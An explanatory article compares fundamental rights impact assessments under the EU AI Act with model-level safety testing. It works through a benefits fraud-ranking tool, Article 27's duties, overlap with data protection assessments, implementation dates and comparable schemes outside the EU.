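# Fundamental rights impact assessment of AI systems compared with model-level safety testing

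## What is a fundamental rights impact assessment, and what is a model-level safety test?

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a structured examination of how a particular use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system will affect people's legal rights. A model-level safety test is an experiment on the model, the trained component inside such a system. Testers give the model inputs and record what it can do or tends to produce, usually before release and apart from any one use. The European Union's 2024 AI Act, amended in 2026, requires certain bodies that use AI systems to carry out a FRIA and requires developers of the most capable general models to test those models.

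### One tool, two sets of questions

Suppose a benefits office buys a tool that ranks claimants by the likelihood that they are being overpaid. Each month, caseworkers check the claimants at the top of the list for fraud.

Someone testing the model measures how good the ranking is. Suppose the office pays 10,000 people and overpays 300 of them, and the tool flags 500. If 150 of those 500 were overpaid, 30% of the flags are right, against 3% for names drawn at random, and the tool finds half of all the overpayments. The tester would probably also check whether the mistakes fall more heavily on some groups, such as women or people born abroad, and whether the score changes sharply when a trivial field in the record changes. The tester can do all of this with old case files, without meeting any claimants.

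A lawyer for one of the 350 people whom the tool flagged by mistake starts with different questions. What law allowed the office to score the client? Which records went into the score, and did she know? Did her payments stop while a caseworker reviewed her file, and if so, for how long? Can she find out why she was flagged and get someone to change the decision? Could the office have caught as many overpayments by comparing declared income with tax records, without profiling every claimant? Few of the answers are in the tester's results. The error rates are the same whether a mistaken flag leads to a phone call, which is a nuisance, or to three months without rent money, which is much worse.

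The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) use almost exactly this tool as an example. The system flags benefit applications for signs of fraud, and a human case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission classes the system as high-risk even though a human makes that decision, because the flag determines which applications face "further scrutiny, delay, suspension or potential refusal". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding, but expects national authorities to follow them.

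"High-risk" is a legal category that carries strict duties, and a system can belong to it without anyone having found a fault in it. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is on a list in the Act that includes hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, with exceptions for minor tasks. The rules for the listed uses start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026.

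### Rights, interferences and violations

In EU law, fundamental rights are the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the EU institutions proclaimed in 2000 and which has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009. The corresponding term in international law is "human rights", and *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) cites the EU's rights agency for the view that the two are similar in substance. The claimant in the example could point to her rights to private life, protection of personal data, non-discrimination, social security and an effective remedy before a court. A single use of AI commonly affects several rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) gives the example of a companion robot in a school, which may affect the right to education, the rights of the child and freedom of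 thought, among others.

Some of these rights give her a weaker claim than others. FRA's *Article 52*, a page from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, reproduces the explanations accompanying the Charter, which distinguish rights from "principles" that courts use only to interpret and review legislation and that give nobody a direct claim to positive action by the state. The article on social security contains both rights and principles. The Charter also binds member states only when they implement EU law. Otherwise, the claimant would have to rely on her national constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights. Where the Charter and the Convention contain the same right, the Charter must protect it at least as strongly as the Convention does.

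Lawyers call any limitation of a right an interference, and many interferences are lawful. A benefits office that reads a claimant's bank statements interferes with her private life, but it may have good reason to. Interference comes in degrees. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) gives a scale that runs from staring at someone in a crowd to filming them there, then filming them in their living room through an open window, and finally filming them in the toilet. A violation is an interference without a justification, and unlike interference it does not come in degrees.

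Article 52(1) of the Charter contains the test for justification, usually called the proportionality test. The text mentions law, essence, necessity and the general interest, and courts have worked out the rest. Applied to the fraud-ranking tool, it goes roughly like this:

1. *Basis in law.* A law must provide for the interference. The office needs a legal power to profile claimants, and that power has to extend to the data it uses.
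2. *Essence.* The core of the right must survive. If claimants had no way at all to contest a decision, their right to a remedy would arguably be gone rather than limited.
3. *Legitimate aim.* The interference must serve a general interest that the EU recognises, or protect the rights of others. Protecting public money from fraud will usually pass.
4. *Suitability.* The measure must actually help. A ranking no better than chance fails here.
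5. *Necessity.* There must be no milder way to get the same result, such as a simple income check or a score that uses fewer records.
6. *Balance.* Even a useful and necessary measure may cost the people on the receiving end too much for what it achieves.

The wording goes back to an April 2000 judgment on milk quotas, in which the EU Court of Justice allowed restrictions on rights if they were not disproportionate and did not undermine the "very substance" of the right. The article *Limits on Limitations* supports the view that courts should check whether a restriction respects the essence of a right before they consider proportionality. Otherwise a sufficiently important aim might outweigh even the core of a right, and the separate protection of the essence would have no effect.

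The Court gave some indication of how to strike this balance in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), one of several surveillance cases that Malgieri and Santos discuss. It held that one must measure how serious the interference is and then check that the importance of the aim is proportionate to it. In an earlier case, *Tele2 Sverige*, it had found that retaining phone users' traffic and location data was such a serious interference that, among crime-fighting aims, only combating serious crime could justify it.

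The tester's results are therefore relevant to the legal argument. The comparison of 30% with 3% is evidence of suitability, and a trial showing that a version with ten data fields ranks as well as one with fifty would be evidence that the larger version is unnecessary. But no test of the model can provide a legal basis, and the balance depends heavily on what happens to people after they are flagged.

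Only a court can give a final answer on whether someone has violated a right. An office that assesses its own tool before using it is predicting events that have not happened, and it has not heard from any claimants. Malgieri and Santos distinguish this work of predicting and reducing severe effects from the work of courts, which determine afterwards whether an infringement took place. *Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) follows the same division in its toolkit for large online platforms, which must assess their effects on fundamental rights under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Assessors using it judge the degree of interference with a right rather than whether the right has been violated, because a violation is often a legal conclusion.

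The office's own verdict on the balance also should not be final because the office is a party to the dispute and wants the savings. If its verdict were final, the claimant's right to a remedy would mean very little. A regulator may step in first, but a court can review the regulator's decision too. As Malgieri and Santos observe, waiting for a court ruling every time would resolve the uncertainty but is not practical. A FRIA is therefore a reasoned estimate that somebody has to make early, and an office can still lose in court even if its FRIA has no flaws.

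### Model, system and use

The tester and the lawyer examine somewhat different things. The model is the part that training produces. In the example, it is a set of learned numbers that turns a claimant's record into a score. A benefits office cannot use the model by itself. The model becomes part of an AI system when it is combined with a feed from the payments database, a screen for caseworkers and a stated purpose. The AI Act's recitals give a user interface as an example of what must be added to a model to make an AI system. Deployment is the use of that system in a particular office, with that office's staff, deadlines, letters and appeal procedure.

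The distinction between models and systems matters legally because the EU and other regulators assign separate obligations to the suppliers of each. It is also hard to draw. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes how definitions from the early years of machine learning fit poorly with today's large language models, which are not obviously "models of" anything. Software agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, are another difficult case. The European Commission considers that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

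A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is one that can do many distinct tasks and be built into many systems. The Commission's examples for public benefits show that a system's classification depends on how it is used. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about whether an applicant qualifies for care is high-risk. A chatbot that only looks up facts for the handler, such as the applicant's age, is exempt from the strict rules if the handler reviews its output. Software that only sends an application to the right official is outside the category altogether. All three systems could use the same language model, and its test results would be the same in each case.

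The law similarly distinguishes providers from deployers. In the definitions that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and brings it to market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer, though an office that commissions a tool and runs it under its own name would be both.

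The claimant, unlike these two, is an affected person. She did not choose the tool, never sees its screen and may not know it exists. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introductory page on the law, gives a related reason for the regulation. Often nobody can find out why a system produced a particular result, so it is hard to tell whether an applicant for a public benefit was unfairly disadvantaged.

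### Where rights assessment came from

Impact assessment began in environmental law and was later applied to AI. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead with them, and the European Community introduced a similar duty in 1985. Other fields mostly adopted the procedure, which was to assess effects before building, consider alternatives and record the findings. By the mid-1990s, privacy specialists had their own version, the privacy impact assessment.

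Human rights became part of impact assessment through standards for business. In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect them, and people who suffer abuses should have access to a remedy. Companies meet their responsibility through due diligence, which requires them to identify their actual and potential effects on people, act on what they find, check whether the action worked and account for it publicly. The severity of an effect depends on how grave it is, how many people it reaches and how hard it is to undo, and rights assessments of AI still use these criteria. The Principles are not a treaty and do not by themselves bind any company.

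Companies put them into practice with human rights impact assessments, such as the one at the Bisha mine in Eritrea in 2014. Mantelero notes two weaknesses in these assessments as a means of prevention. Companies have mainly used them in response to situations that were already critical, and have remained free to choose which recommendations to follow.

Since 2018, EU data protection law has required a related exercise, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), before an organisation begins risky processing of personal data. During the negotiations over the AI Act, some argued that the FRIA was redundant because the DPIA already covered risks to people's rights and freedoms. Mantelero replies that, in practice, DPIAs address rights other than data protection only minimally and force them into data protection categories, so a reader can hardly tell why the assessor considered, for example,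 a risk of discrimination tolerable. The European Parliament pressed for the FRIA, and it was included in the Act.

The FRIA fits a little awkwardly in the Act, which is mainly a product safety law. Product safety law accepts some remaining danger in return for benefits, as it does with chemicals. Mantelero argues that this reasoning cannot extend to fundamental rights. On this view, a product's usefulness does not make a high risk to somebody's rights acceptable, and a restriction can be justified only through the balancing of competing interests that courts already require. If he is right, the benefits office has to work through the proportionality test in its FRIA and cannot simply set its savings against the 350 mistaken flags.

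### Where model testing came from

Engineers developed model testing, and it had little basis in law until recently. Machine learning researchers have long compared models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. In the ImageNet contest, which ran from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. A sudden drop in the error rate in 2012 led much of the field to take up neural networks. Benchmarks worked very well for comparing models because other people could reproduce the scores, but they were not designed to find out whether a model is safe.

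To test models for safety, developers borrowed a method from software security, where companies had for decades paid specialists to break into their systems before criminals did. In AI, this is called red teaming, a term from the military. People try to make a model produce something it should not, such as instructions for a weapon or someone's private data. A red team keeps trying new approaches instead of working through a fixed list of questions, as a benchmark does, so it can find failures that nobody had thought to list. But because there is no fixed list, it is also hard to interpret the result when a red team finds nothing.

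Developers then began to use such tests to help decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for nine months while it studied possible misuse. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a long account of the model's risks, drawing on tests by more than fifty outside experts. These reviews have focused mainly on a model's users, including malicious ones. That focus leaves out people who are affected by a system without using it, such as a claimant whose file passes through a fraud-ranking tool.

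## What does the law require before a high-risk system is used?

From 2 December 2027, a benefits office will have to write down whom a fraud-ranking tool could harm, and what the office will do if that harm occurs, before it starts using the tool. Article 27 of the AI Act, *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, sets out this duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rewrote two of the Article's five paragraphs in July 2026. Much of the dispute over the Article concerns what it does not require.

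### Who has to carry out a FRIA

Article 27 of the Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only for systems that are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, and only some of the organisations that use those systems must carry one out.

Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must carry out a FRIA for every use on the list except the running of critical infrastructure. *Recital 96* of the Act mentions education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations may provide such services. A charity that lets social housing would probably count. A private clinic with no public contract is harder to classify, because the Act does not define a public service.

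Other organisations must carry out a FRIA because of what they use the system for. They include lenders and others that assess people's creditworthiness, and insurers that use AI to assess risks and set prices for life and health cover. The duty does not cover car and home insurers. The credit entry excludes tools for detecting financial fraud, so a bank can look for fraud among its customers without a FRIA, but a benefits office needs one to do the same with its claimants.

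Most private employers have no FRIA duty either. If a supermarket chain and a public hospital buy the same software for ranking job applicants, only the hospital has to carry out a FRIA, even though the software is high-risk in both places and an applicant wrongly ranked last loses the chance of a job at either. The supermarket must still follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and usually carry out a DPIA. The hospital needs no FRIA for a diagnostic tool that is high-risk only as a medical device, because Article 27 does not cover regulated products. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists the limited scope among the Article's weaknesses.

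| Deployer and use | FRIA required? | Summary open to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits office ranking claimants for fraud checks | Yes | Yes |
| Police force assessing the reliability of evidence | Yes | No |
| Private bank scoring loan applicants | Yes | No |
| Private health insurer setting individual premiums | Yes | No |
| Supermarket chain ranking job applicants | No | No |
| City water company controlling the supply | No | No |
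| Public hospital using an AI medical device | No | No |

### What the assessment must contain

Article 27 lists six elements. For the fraud-ranking tool they would look roughly like this:

- (a) *Process.* The deployer describes the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose. The office would trace the path from the monthly payments run to the flag, the caseworker's check and the letter to the claimant.
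- (b) *Time.* It states over what period and how often it intends to use the system, for example once a month for the three years of the contract.
- (c) *People.* It identifies the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect "in the specific context". Claimants are the obvious category, but their partners and children may live on the same payment.
- (d) *Risks.* It sets out the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information that the provider has to supply. The tester's results belong here, including the finding that 350 of 500 flags were wrong.
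- (e) *Oversight.* It describes how it will implement human oversight according to the instructions for use. A useful answer would cover who reviews a flag, how long they have for it and whether they can ignore it.
- (f) *Response.* It sets out what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints.

The Article's opening sentence calls for "an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights", but none of these six elements mentions fundamental rights. Element (d) covers "risks of harm", and only the recital connects that harm to people's rights. An office could complete all six elements by listing only financial loss and distress as harms, without naming a right. The list alone would not prevent this, though it would be a poor reading of the Article.

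The list also leaves out much of the proportionality test, with no element for the legal basis of the use, milder alternatives or the final balance. A FRIA therefore has no obvious place to consider whether a simple income check would do as well. EU data protection law, by contrast, expressly requires a DPIA to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The office may still have to consider the income check, because the Charter binds it wherever it implements EU law.

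Element (f) covers only the measures to take if a risk materialises, which in this example means after a claimant has lost her rent money. Human oversight, in element (e), is the main preventive measure, although the recital also treats complaint handling as a way to reduce risks.

Article 27 does not set a maximum level of risk. An office could conclude that its tool will probably harm many claimants, describe a complaints desk, submit the form and start using the tool without breaching Article 27. The use might still be unlawful under the Charter, data protection law or anti-discrimination law, but someone would have to bring a separate case. The rules on DPIAs are stricter. If a high risk remains after the organisation has taken measures to reduce it, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it begins, and the authority can forbid the processing.

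Claimants have no guaranteed part in the assessment. Under the recital, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate, but Article 27 does not mention this. CECU objects to the "minimal procedural safeguards" and wants people outside the deploying organisation to participate actively in the assessment. A benefits office that never speaks to claimants might overlook children who depend on the same payment, and nothing in Article 27 would require it to check for them.

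### First use, reuse and updating

The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment that the provider has already made. The Article has no test of similarity, but since the FRIA concerns the effects of a use in its specific context, it seems right to compare the uses and not the software. Forty municipal offices that run the same tool under the same rules and send the same letters could sensibly rely on one assessment. This makes much less sense if one office telephones the people on the list and another stops their payments.

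A deployer must update the information if it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date. The law sets no fixed interval for review. A new version of the ranking model with different error rates would affect element (d), and the office would probably notice because someone has to install it. A staff cut that leaves caseworkers five minutes per file would affect element (e) just as much, but it involves no installation, so the office could easily fail to update the assessment.

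### Who sees the result

After the assessment, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act) and submit the completed questionnaire. Deployers may be exempt from this requirement when the authority has allowed a system to be used for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. Article 27 does not require the authority to reply or approve the assessment, and it sets no waiting period. A regulator with concerns about the assessment would have to use its general powers of investigation.

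An office that skips the FRIA breaks the law, but the penalty is uncertain. Article 99 of the Act sets maximum fines for specific breaches, including breaches of deployers' general duties under Article 26, but it does not list the FRIA. The penalty for skipping it therefore depends mostly on national law, and each member state also decides how far to fine its own public authorities.

The public will see at most a summary of the FRIA. Under the Commission's *Article 49*, public authorities and those acting on their behalf must register their use of a listed high-risk system in an EU database before they begin. The Commission's *Annex VIII* requires the entry to summarise the FRIA's findings and the DPIA, if there is one. Banks and insurers do not have to register their use unless they act for a public authority. A bank's FRIA goes to the regulator, but a customer refused a loan has no database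 entry to look up.

Entries for the police and for migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Each entry contains only the deployer's details, those of the person who submitted it and a link to the provider's entry, with no summary of the FRIA. The supervising authority still receives the completed questionnaire through the notification, but a traveller or a suspect has no public record to consult.

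Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, have more access. Since the 2026 amendment, they send requests for documents under the AI Act to the market surveillance authority. The authority must provide the documents without undue delay, obtaining them from the deployer if necessary. The European Parliament and Council specified that these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to go to the deployer directly. An equality body investigating the fraud-ranking tool could therefore read the whole FRIA if it knows the tool exists and can show that it needs the document for its work.

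### The link to the data protection assessment

An office that profiles its claimants will nearly always have to complete both a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and the two overlap. Under the original rule, which is still on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, if a DPIA already met some of the FRIA obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" it. The law firm activeMind.legal took this to mean that a DPIA could cover part of a FRIA but could not replace it. Under the amended rule, the deployer may cross-refer to the DPIA in the FRIA or copy the relevant parts across. The official questionnaire must allow both options.

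Because the form accepts references to the DPIA, an office facing a deadline could fill in the FRIA by citing its finished DPIA, without considering anything except data. The FRIA would then repeat the thin treatment of other rights that Mantelero found in DPIAs.

The wording gives such an office little justification, however. A deployer may use the DPIA "when conducting" the FRIA, so it must still conduct a FRIA, and it may carry over only the relevant parts of the DPIA. A good DPIA could supply most of the description of the process and some of the risks. It often won't cover people whose data the tool does not process, such as a claimant's children, or how a caseworker can overrule a flag. The new rule is arguably stricter than the old one, because a FRIA that contains cross-references must address all six elements, even if only by cross-reference, whereas one that merely complements a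 DPIA could be limited to what the DPIA left out.

Article 27 requires the deployer to send the market surveillance authority the completed questionnaire, but not to attach the DPIA. If the section on risks only cites a page of the DPIA, the authority will have to request the DPIA to learn what the risks are.

DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form, lets organisations share work between the two assessments while keeping them distinct. It begins with a single description of the project, its data, the AI system and the parties involved. It then has separate checks for whether the organisation needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA. The DPIA part covers necessity, proportionality and the opinion of the people whose data the organisation processes. An office that completes the whole form will have considered less intrusive alternatives, at least for personal data.

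### When the duty begins

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council postponed it to 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for listed uses, and postponed the rules for high-risk products to 2 August 2028. They said they did so because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

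In the meantime, no AI system is legally high-risk under EU law, because the rule that defines the category is among those postponed, as noted in a working paper from the Council of the EU. Some related rights may formally apply already, such as an affected person's right under Article 86 to have a decision explained, but they have no practical effect until the category exists. The duty to carry out a DPIA has not been postponed.

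Systems already on the market have even longer to comply. If a system was on the market or in service before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A benefits office that has used a system to rank claimants since 2025 could therefore carry out its first FRIA after five years of use, although the assessment is supposed to come before deployment.

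Private deployers have no such final deadline. Under the regulation's recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model was sold or put into service. Other units of the same model may follow "without any additional obligations" as long as the design stays the same. The recital is mainly about providers, but the rule covers all operators, including deployers. Read literally, the text would let a bank start using a credit-scoring product in 2029 without a FRIA because another bank bought the same unchanged product in 2027. A regulator might well resist that reading, since it would make the second bank's duty depend on a sale in which it had no part. Vendors also update their models often, and a significant design change ends the exemption.

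### The draft questionnaire

Under the Act, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, writes the questionnaire that deployers must submit. It published a draft on 16 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes questions that follow the six elements of Article 27 and were written with input from the EU's rights agency. An explanatory notice published with the draft covers who must carry out a FRIA, when they must do it and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

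The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office is also looking for deployers to try the questionnaire on one of their own systems, and it asked volunteers to come forward by 4 December 2026. If too many apply, it may choose among them to cover different uses, organisation sizes and member states. It will later turn the final version into an online tool.

ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked in April 2025 for a meaningful public consultation on the questionnaire and for guidance on how to carry out a FRIA. The Commission has now started the consultation and drafted at least some of the guidance. The questionnaire's content matters because every FRIA will have to use it, and most offices will probably treat its questions as the whole of their duty. A question about milder alternatives would bring the necessity test into every FRIA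 in the EU. Article 27 does not mention that test, so without the question, offices would have to think of it themselves.

The trial is also limited because deployers may not notice what their answers miss. A benefits office is well placed to report whether the questions are clear and how long they take to answer, but less well placed to spot an omission that matters to claimants. Claimants' organisations can raise such points in the public consultation, though they will be commenting on a blank form, not a completed assessment of a tool they know.

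### The provider's own duty

The provider of a high-risk system must consider fundamental rights before the deployer does. Under the Commission's *Article 9*, it must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the system's intended use. It estimates how serious the risks are under both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, adds what it learns from monitoring the system after sale, and takes measures against the risks. This duty covers every high-risk system, including the supermarket's hiring software.

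Unlike Article 27, Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance, and to judge the remaining risk "acceptable". *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* treats acceptable residual risk as a core concept of the Act and links it to the principle in safety regulation that a risk should be as low as is reasonably practicable. An engineer can apply that principle to a brake, but it is harder to apply to an error that costs a claimant her rent, because the software company would have to decide on her behalf how many such errors are acceptable. d.pia.lab (2025), a privacy research laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the Commission that it remains unclear what a risk to fundamental rights means in Article 9.

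The provider's duty also excludes much of what worries the claimant's lawyer, because it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through adequate technical information. The company that sells the ranking tool can lower its error rate, test it on claimants born abroad and warn in the manual that most flags are wrong, but it cannot decide whether the office stops payments during a review. It can pass its findings on to the office, which, as the deployer, has to take the provider's information into account when it identifies risks in its FRIA. If the manual gives one overall accuracy figure and no breakdown by group, the office has very little information with which to start assessing discrimination.

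An office that is both provider and deployer of its tool must carry out both assessments. Most providers of listed systems check their own compliance with Article 9, so it is quite possible that nobody outside the provider and deployer will examine either assessment before the tool flags its first claimant.

### How a system can leave the high-risk category

All these duties depend on the system being high-risk, and in the first instance the provider decides whether it is. Under the Commission's *Article 6*, a system with a use on the list is nevertheless not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

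- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of something that a person has already done, such as the style of a finished letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing the file.

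A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the fraud-ranking tool, which scores each claimant from her personal data, does not qualify for the exemption. It is much less clear whether the exemption covers a tool that summarizes each claimant's file for the caseworker. The provider might call this preparatory work, but a summary that leaves out the doctor's note may decide the case, because a caseworker with forty files to get through is unlikely to open the original.

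If the provider claims the exemption wrongly, it avoids duties such as the risk management in Article 9, and the benefits office that buys the product does not have to carry out a FRIA. The provider must document its reasons before it sells the system, show them to national authorities on request and register the system in the EU database. Until 2026, the entry was also to include a short summary of those reasons. The amending regulation removed that item, so the public will see which of the four conditions the provider relies on but not why it thinks the condition applies. The European Parliament and Council defended the shorter entry as more proportionate and pointed out that authorities can still request the full assessment. However, an authority has to suspect a problem before it makes that request, and a published summary would have let claimants' organisations and competitors alert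 it to doubtful claims.

The Commission's guidelines on this classification include worked examples and should make errors less likely. They were due by 2 February 2026 but came late, as IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reported, and at first only as a draft open for comment until 23 June. The Commission later extended the consultation to 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

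### Rules outside the EU

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must consider the severity and likelihood of the effects and, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights are at stake. They must also include testing before first use where appropriate. The treaty therefore puts rights assessment and testing in one framework, whereas the AI Act divides them between two parties. The treaty binds states, not companies, and each state may choose how to deal with private users of AI. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

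Canada has the oldest of these schemes. Since 2019, a government directive has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system, and to publish the result. The assessment places the system on one of four levels, and higher levels require more safeguards. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee responsible for government administration, must approve systems at the top level. It can therefore refuse a system, which Article 27 does not provide for. The directive does not apply to companies or to the provinces.

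In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office governs federal agencies' use of AI. It replaced a Biden administration version but kept a set of minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment that includes the effects on privacy and civil rights. The same agency is responsible for both, and an official must sign the assessment to accept the risk. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using systems that fall short, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum does not cover private companies or the states, which run many American benefits programmes.

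South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026 and covers private companies. It requires a business only to "endeavour" to assess how a product or service using high-impact AI will affect people's fundamental rights before offering it. Businesses have a commercial incentive to do the assessment, because public bodies must give preference to assessed products when they buy high-impact AI.

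## How is a rights assessment carried out?

Article 27 leaves the method of a FRIA to the deployer. Universities, standards bodies, human rights organisations and a data protection authority have all published methods, some of them before the AI Act existed. No two divide the work in quite the same way, but nearly all of it fits into eight steps. For the benefits office and its fraud-ranking tool, they might look like this:

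| Step | Who does it | Evidence | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the decision and the system's part in it | Service manager, with the provider | Workflow, instructions for use, legal powers | Process description |
| Map the people affected | Caseworkers and policy staff | Case records, household data, past complaints | List of groups, including people with no contact with the tool |
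| Identify the rights at stake | Lawyer or rights specialist | The Charter, court judgments | List of rights, with reasons for including or excluding each |
| Consult affected people | Project lead, ideally with a claimants' organisation | Interviews, workshops | Record of what people said and what changed as a result |
| Analyse each effect | Lawyers, caseworkers and data scientists together | Error rates, comparable cases, scenarios | One entry for each right |
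| Choose safeguards | The same team, with managers who control staff and budget | Trials of the proposed measures | Plan with a named person for each measure |
| Proceed, change or stop | Senior official outside the project | The whole file | Signed decision with reasons |
| Monitor and revise | Service manager | Appeals, overruled flags, new error rates | Updated assessment |

In January 2025 APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, presented an assessment method to the Parliament of Catalonia, along with four cases in which organisations had applied it to their own systems. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán et al., 2025) includes the cases as the participants wrote them and does not offer them as best practice. The first case concerns a platform for predicting which university students will drop out. The universities would develop and use the platform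 themselves, so they would be both provider and deployer.

### The decision and the system's part in it

The first step is to write down who decides what, and where the system is used. In the Catalan case, tutors advise students and want to reach those at risk of leaving early. The platform combines records of earlier students with each student's school data, enrolment form, marks and circumstances, such as a job or a scholarship. The universities considered adding health data about students with special educational needs or disabilities, but decided not to.

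The platform turns its prediction into a colour. Green means a better than 80% chance that the student will stay, yellow a likelihood between 20% and 60%, and red a risk of dropping out above 50%. The yellow and red bands overlap, so a student with a 55% risk could be either. This may only be an error in the write-up, but a tutor who has time to see only the red students would need to know which colour applies.

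The Dutch IAMA, which researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021, starts before officials have decided to use an algorithm. They first explain what problem they want to solve, why an algorithm would help and which law allows them to use one. They then discuss the data and the algorithm, and after that how staff will use the output. Finally, they apply to each right much the same test that a court would.

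Assessors using HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, also judge early on whether AI is an appropriate answer to the problem. The method covers effects on democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance to accompany the AI treaty.

The Catalan questionnaire opens with the system's aims, features and data, and has no question about less intrusive alternatives. The published FRIA for the dropout platform doesn't compare it with a simpler approach, such as having tutors call every student who fails two exams in the first term. The universities' DPIA may have covered this, but they did not publish it. DPD en xarxa's combined template has a yes/no box on its opening page, before any rating of risks, on whether less intrusive methods could achieve the same results. Assessors have to answer it, though they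 can do so without much thought.

Mantelero and colleagues leave the balancing of interests until after the ratings, because nobody can judge whether a competing interest outweighs an effect on a right without knowing how serious that effect is. The EU Court of Justice followed the same order in *La Quadrature du Net*.

This reasoning works for the final balance, but much less well for the question of alternatives. The benefits office can ask on the first day whether an income check would catch as many overpayments. If it waits until it has rated every risk, it will probably have bought the software, and if the ratings are low, the question will look pointless. But under the Charter, even a slight interference is unlawful if it is unnecessary. The sensible order is to look for alternatives first, return to them once the ratings show how intrusive each option is, and do the balancing last.

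### The people and the rights

The people affected by a system include some who never use it. The dropout platform most obviously affects current students. It also affects their families, because information about a student's circumstances is often information about the household, and former students, whose records are used to train it. Students labelled green could lose out if tutors spend their limited hours on those labelled red.

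When asked which groups would be affected, including vulnerable ones, the universities answered only "students". They listed families and teachers only as people who should be involved. Their later analysis mentions students who have asked for adjustments to teaching, students who do not identify with a particular gender, and students with different access to technology. If the team had identified these groups at the start, it could have looked for each group's problems then instead of coming across them halfway through.

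HUDERIA is more thorough at this stage. In its first component, the context-based risk analysis, the team looks for sources of risk in the area where the system will be used, the way its developers designed and built it, and the conditions of its deployment. Mantelero and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their examples, an AI tool for reading medical scans may miss cancers because the hospital's scanner produces poor images, although there is nothing wrong with the tool, and a camera system may be proportionate in an area with a high crime rate but disproportionate elsewhere.

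Next, a lawyer or rights specialist works out which rights these effects engage. The universities went through the Charter and chose four: human dignity, private and family life, data protection and non-discrimination. They decided that the platform did not affect the right to education, because it does not restrict access to education.

That seems too narrow. If a tutor sees a red label and steers a student towards an easier degree, the platform has affected her education even though she is still enrolled. Mantelero and colleagues also cite this case as one in which benefits to the right to education make some effects on privacy acceptable, but nobody assessed how the platform might harm that right.

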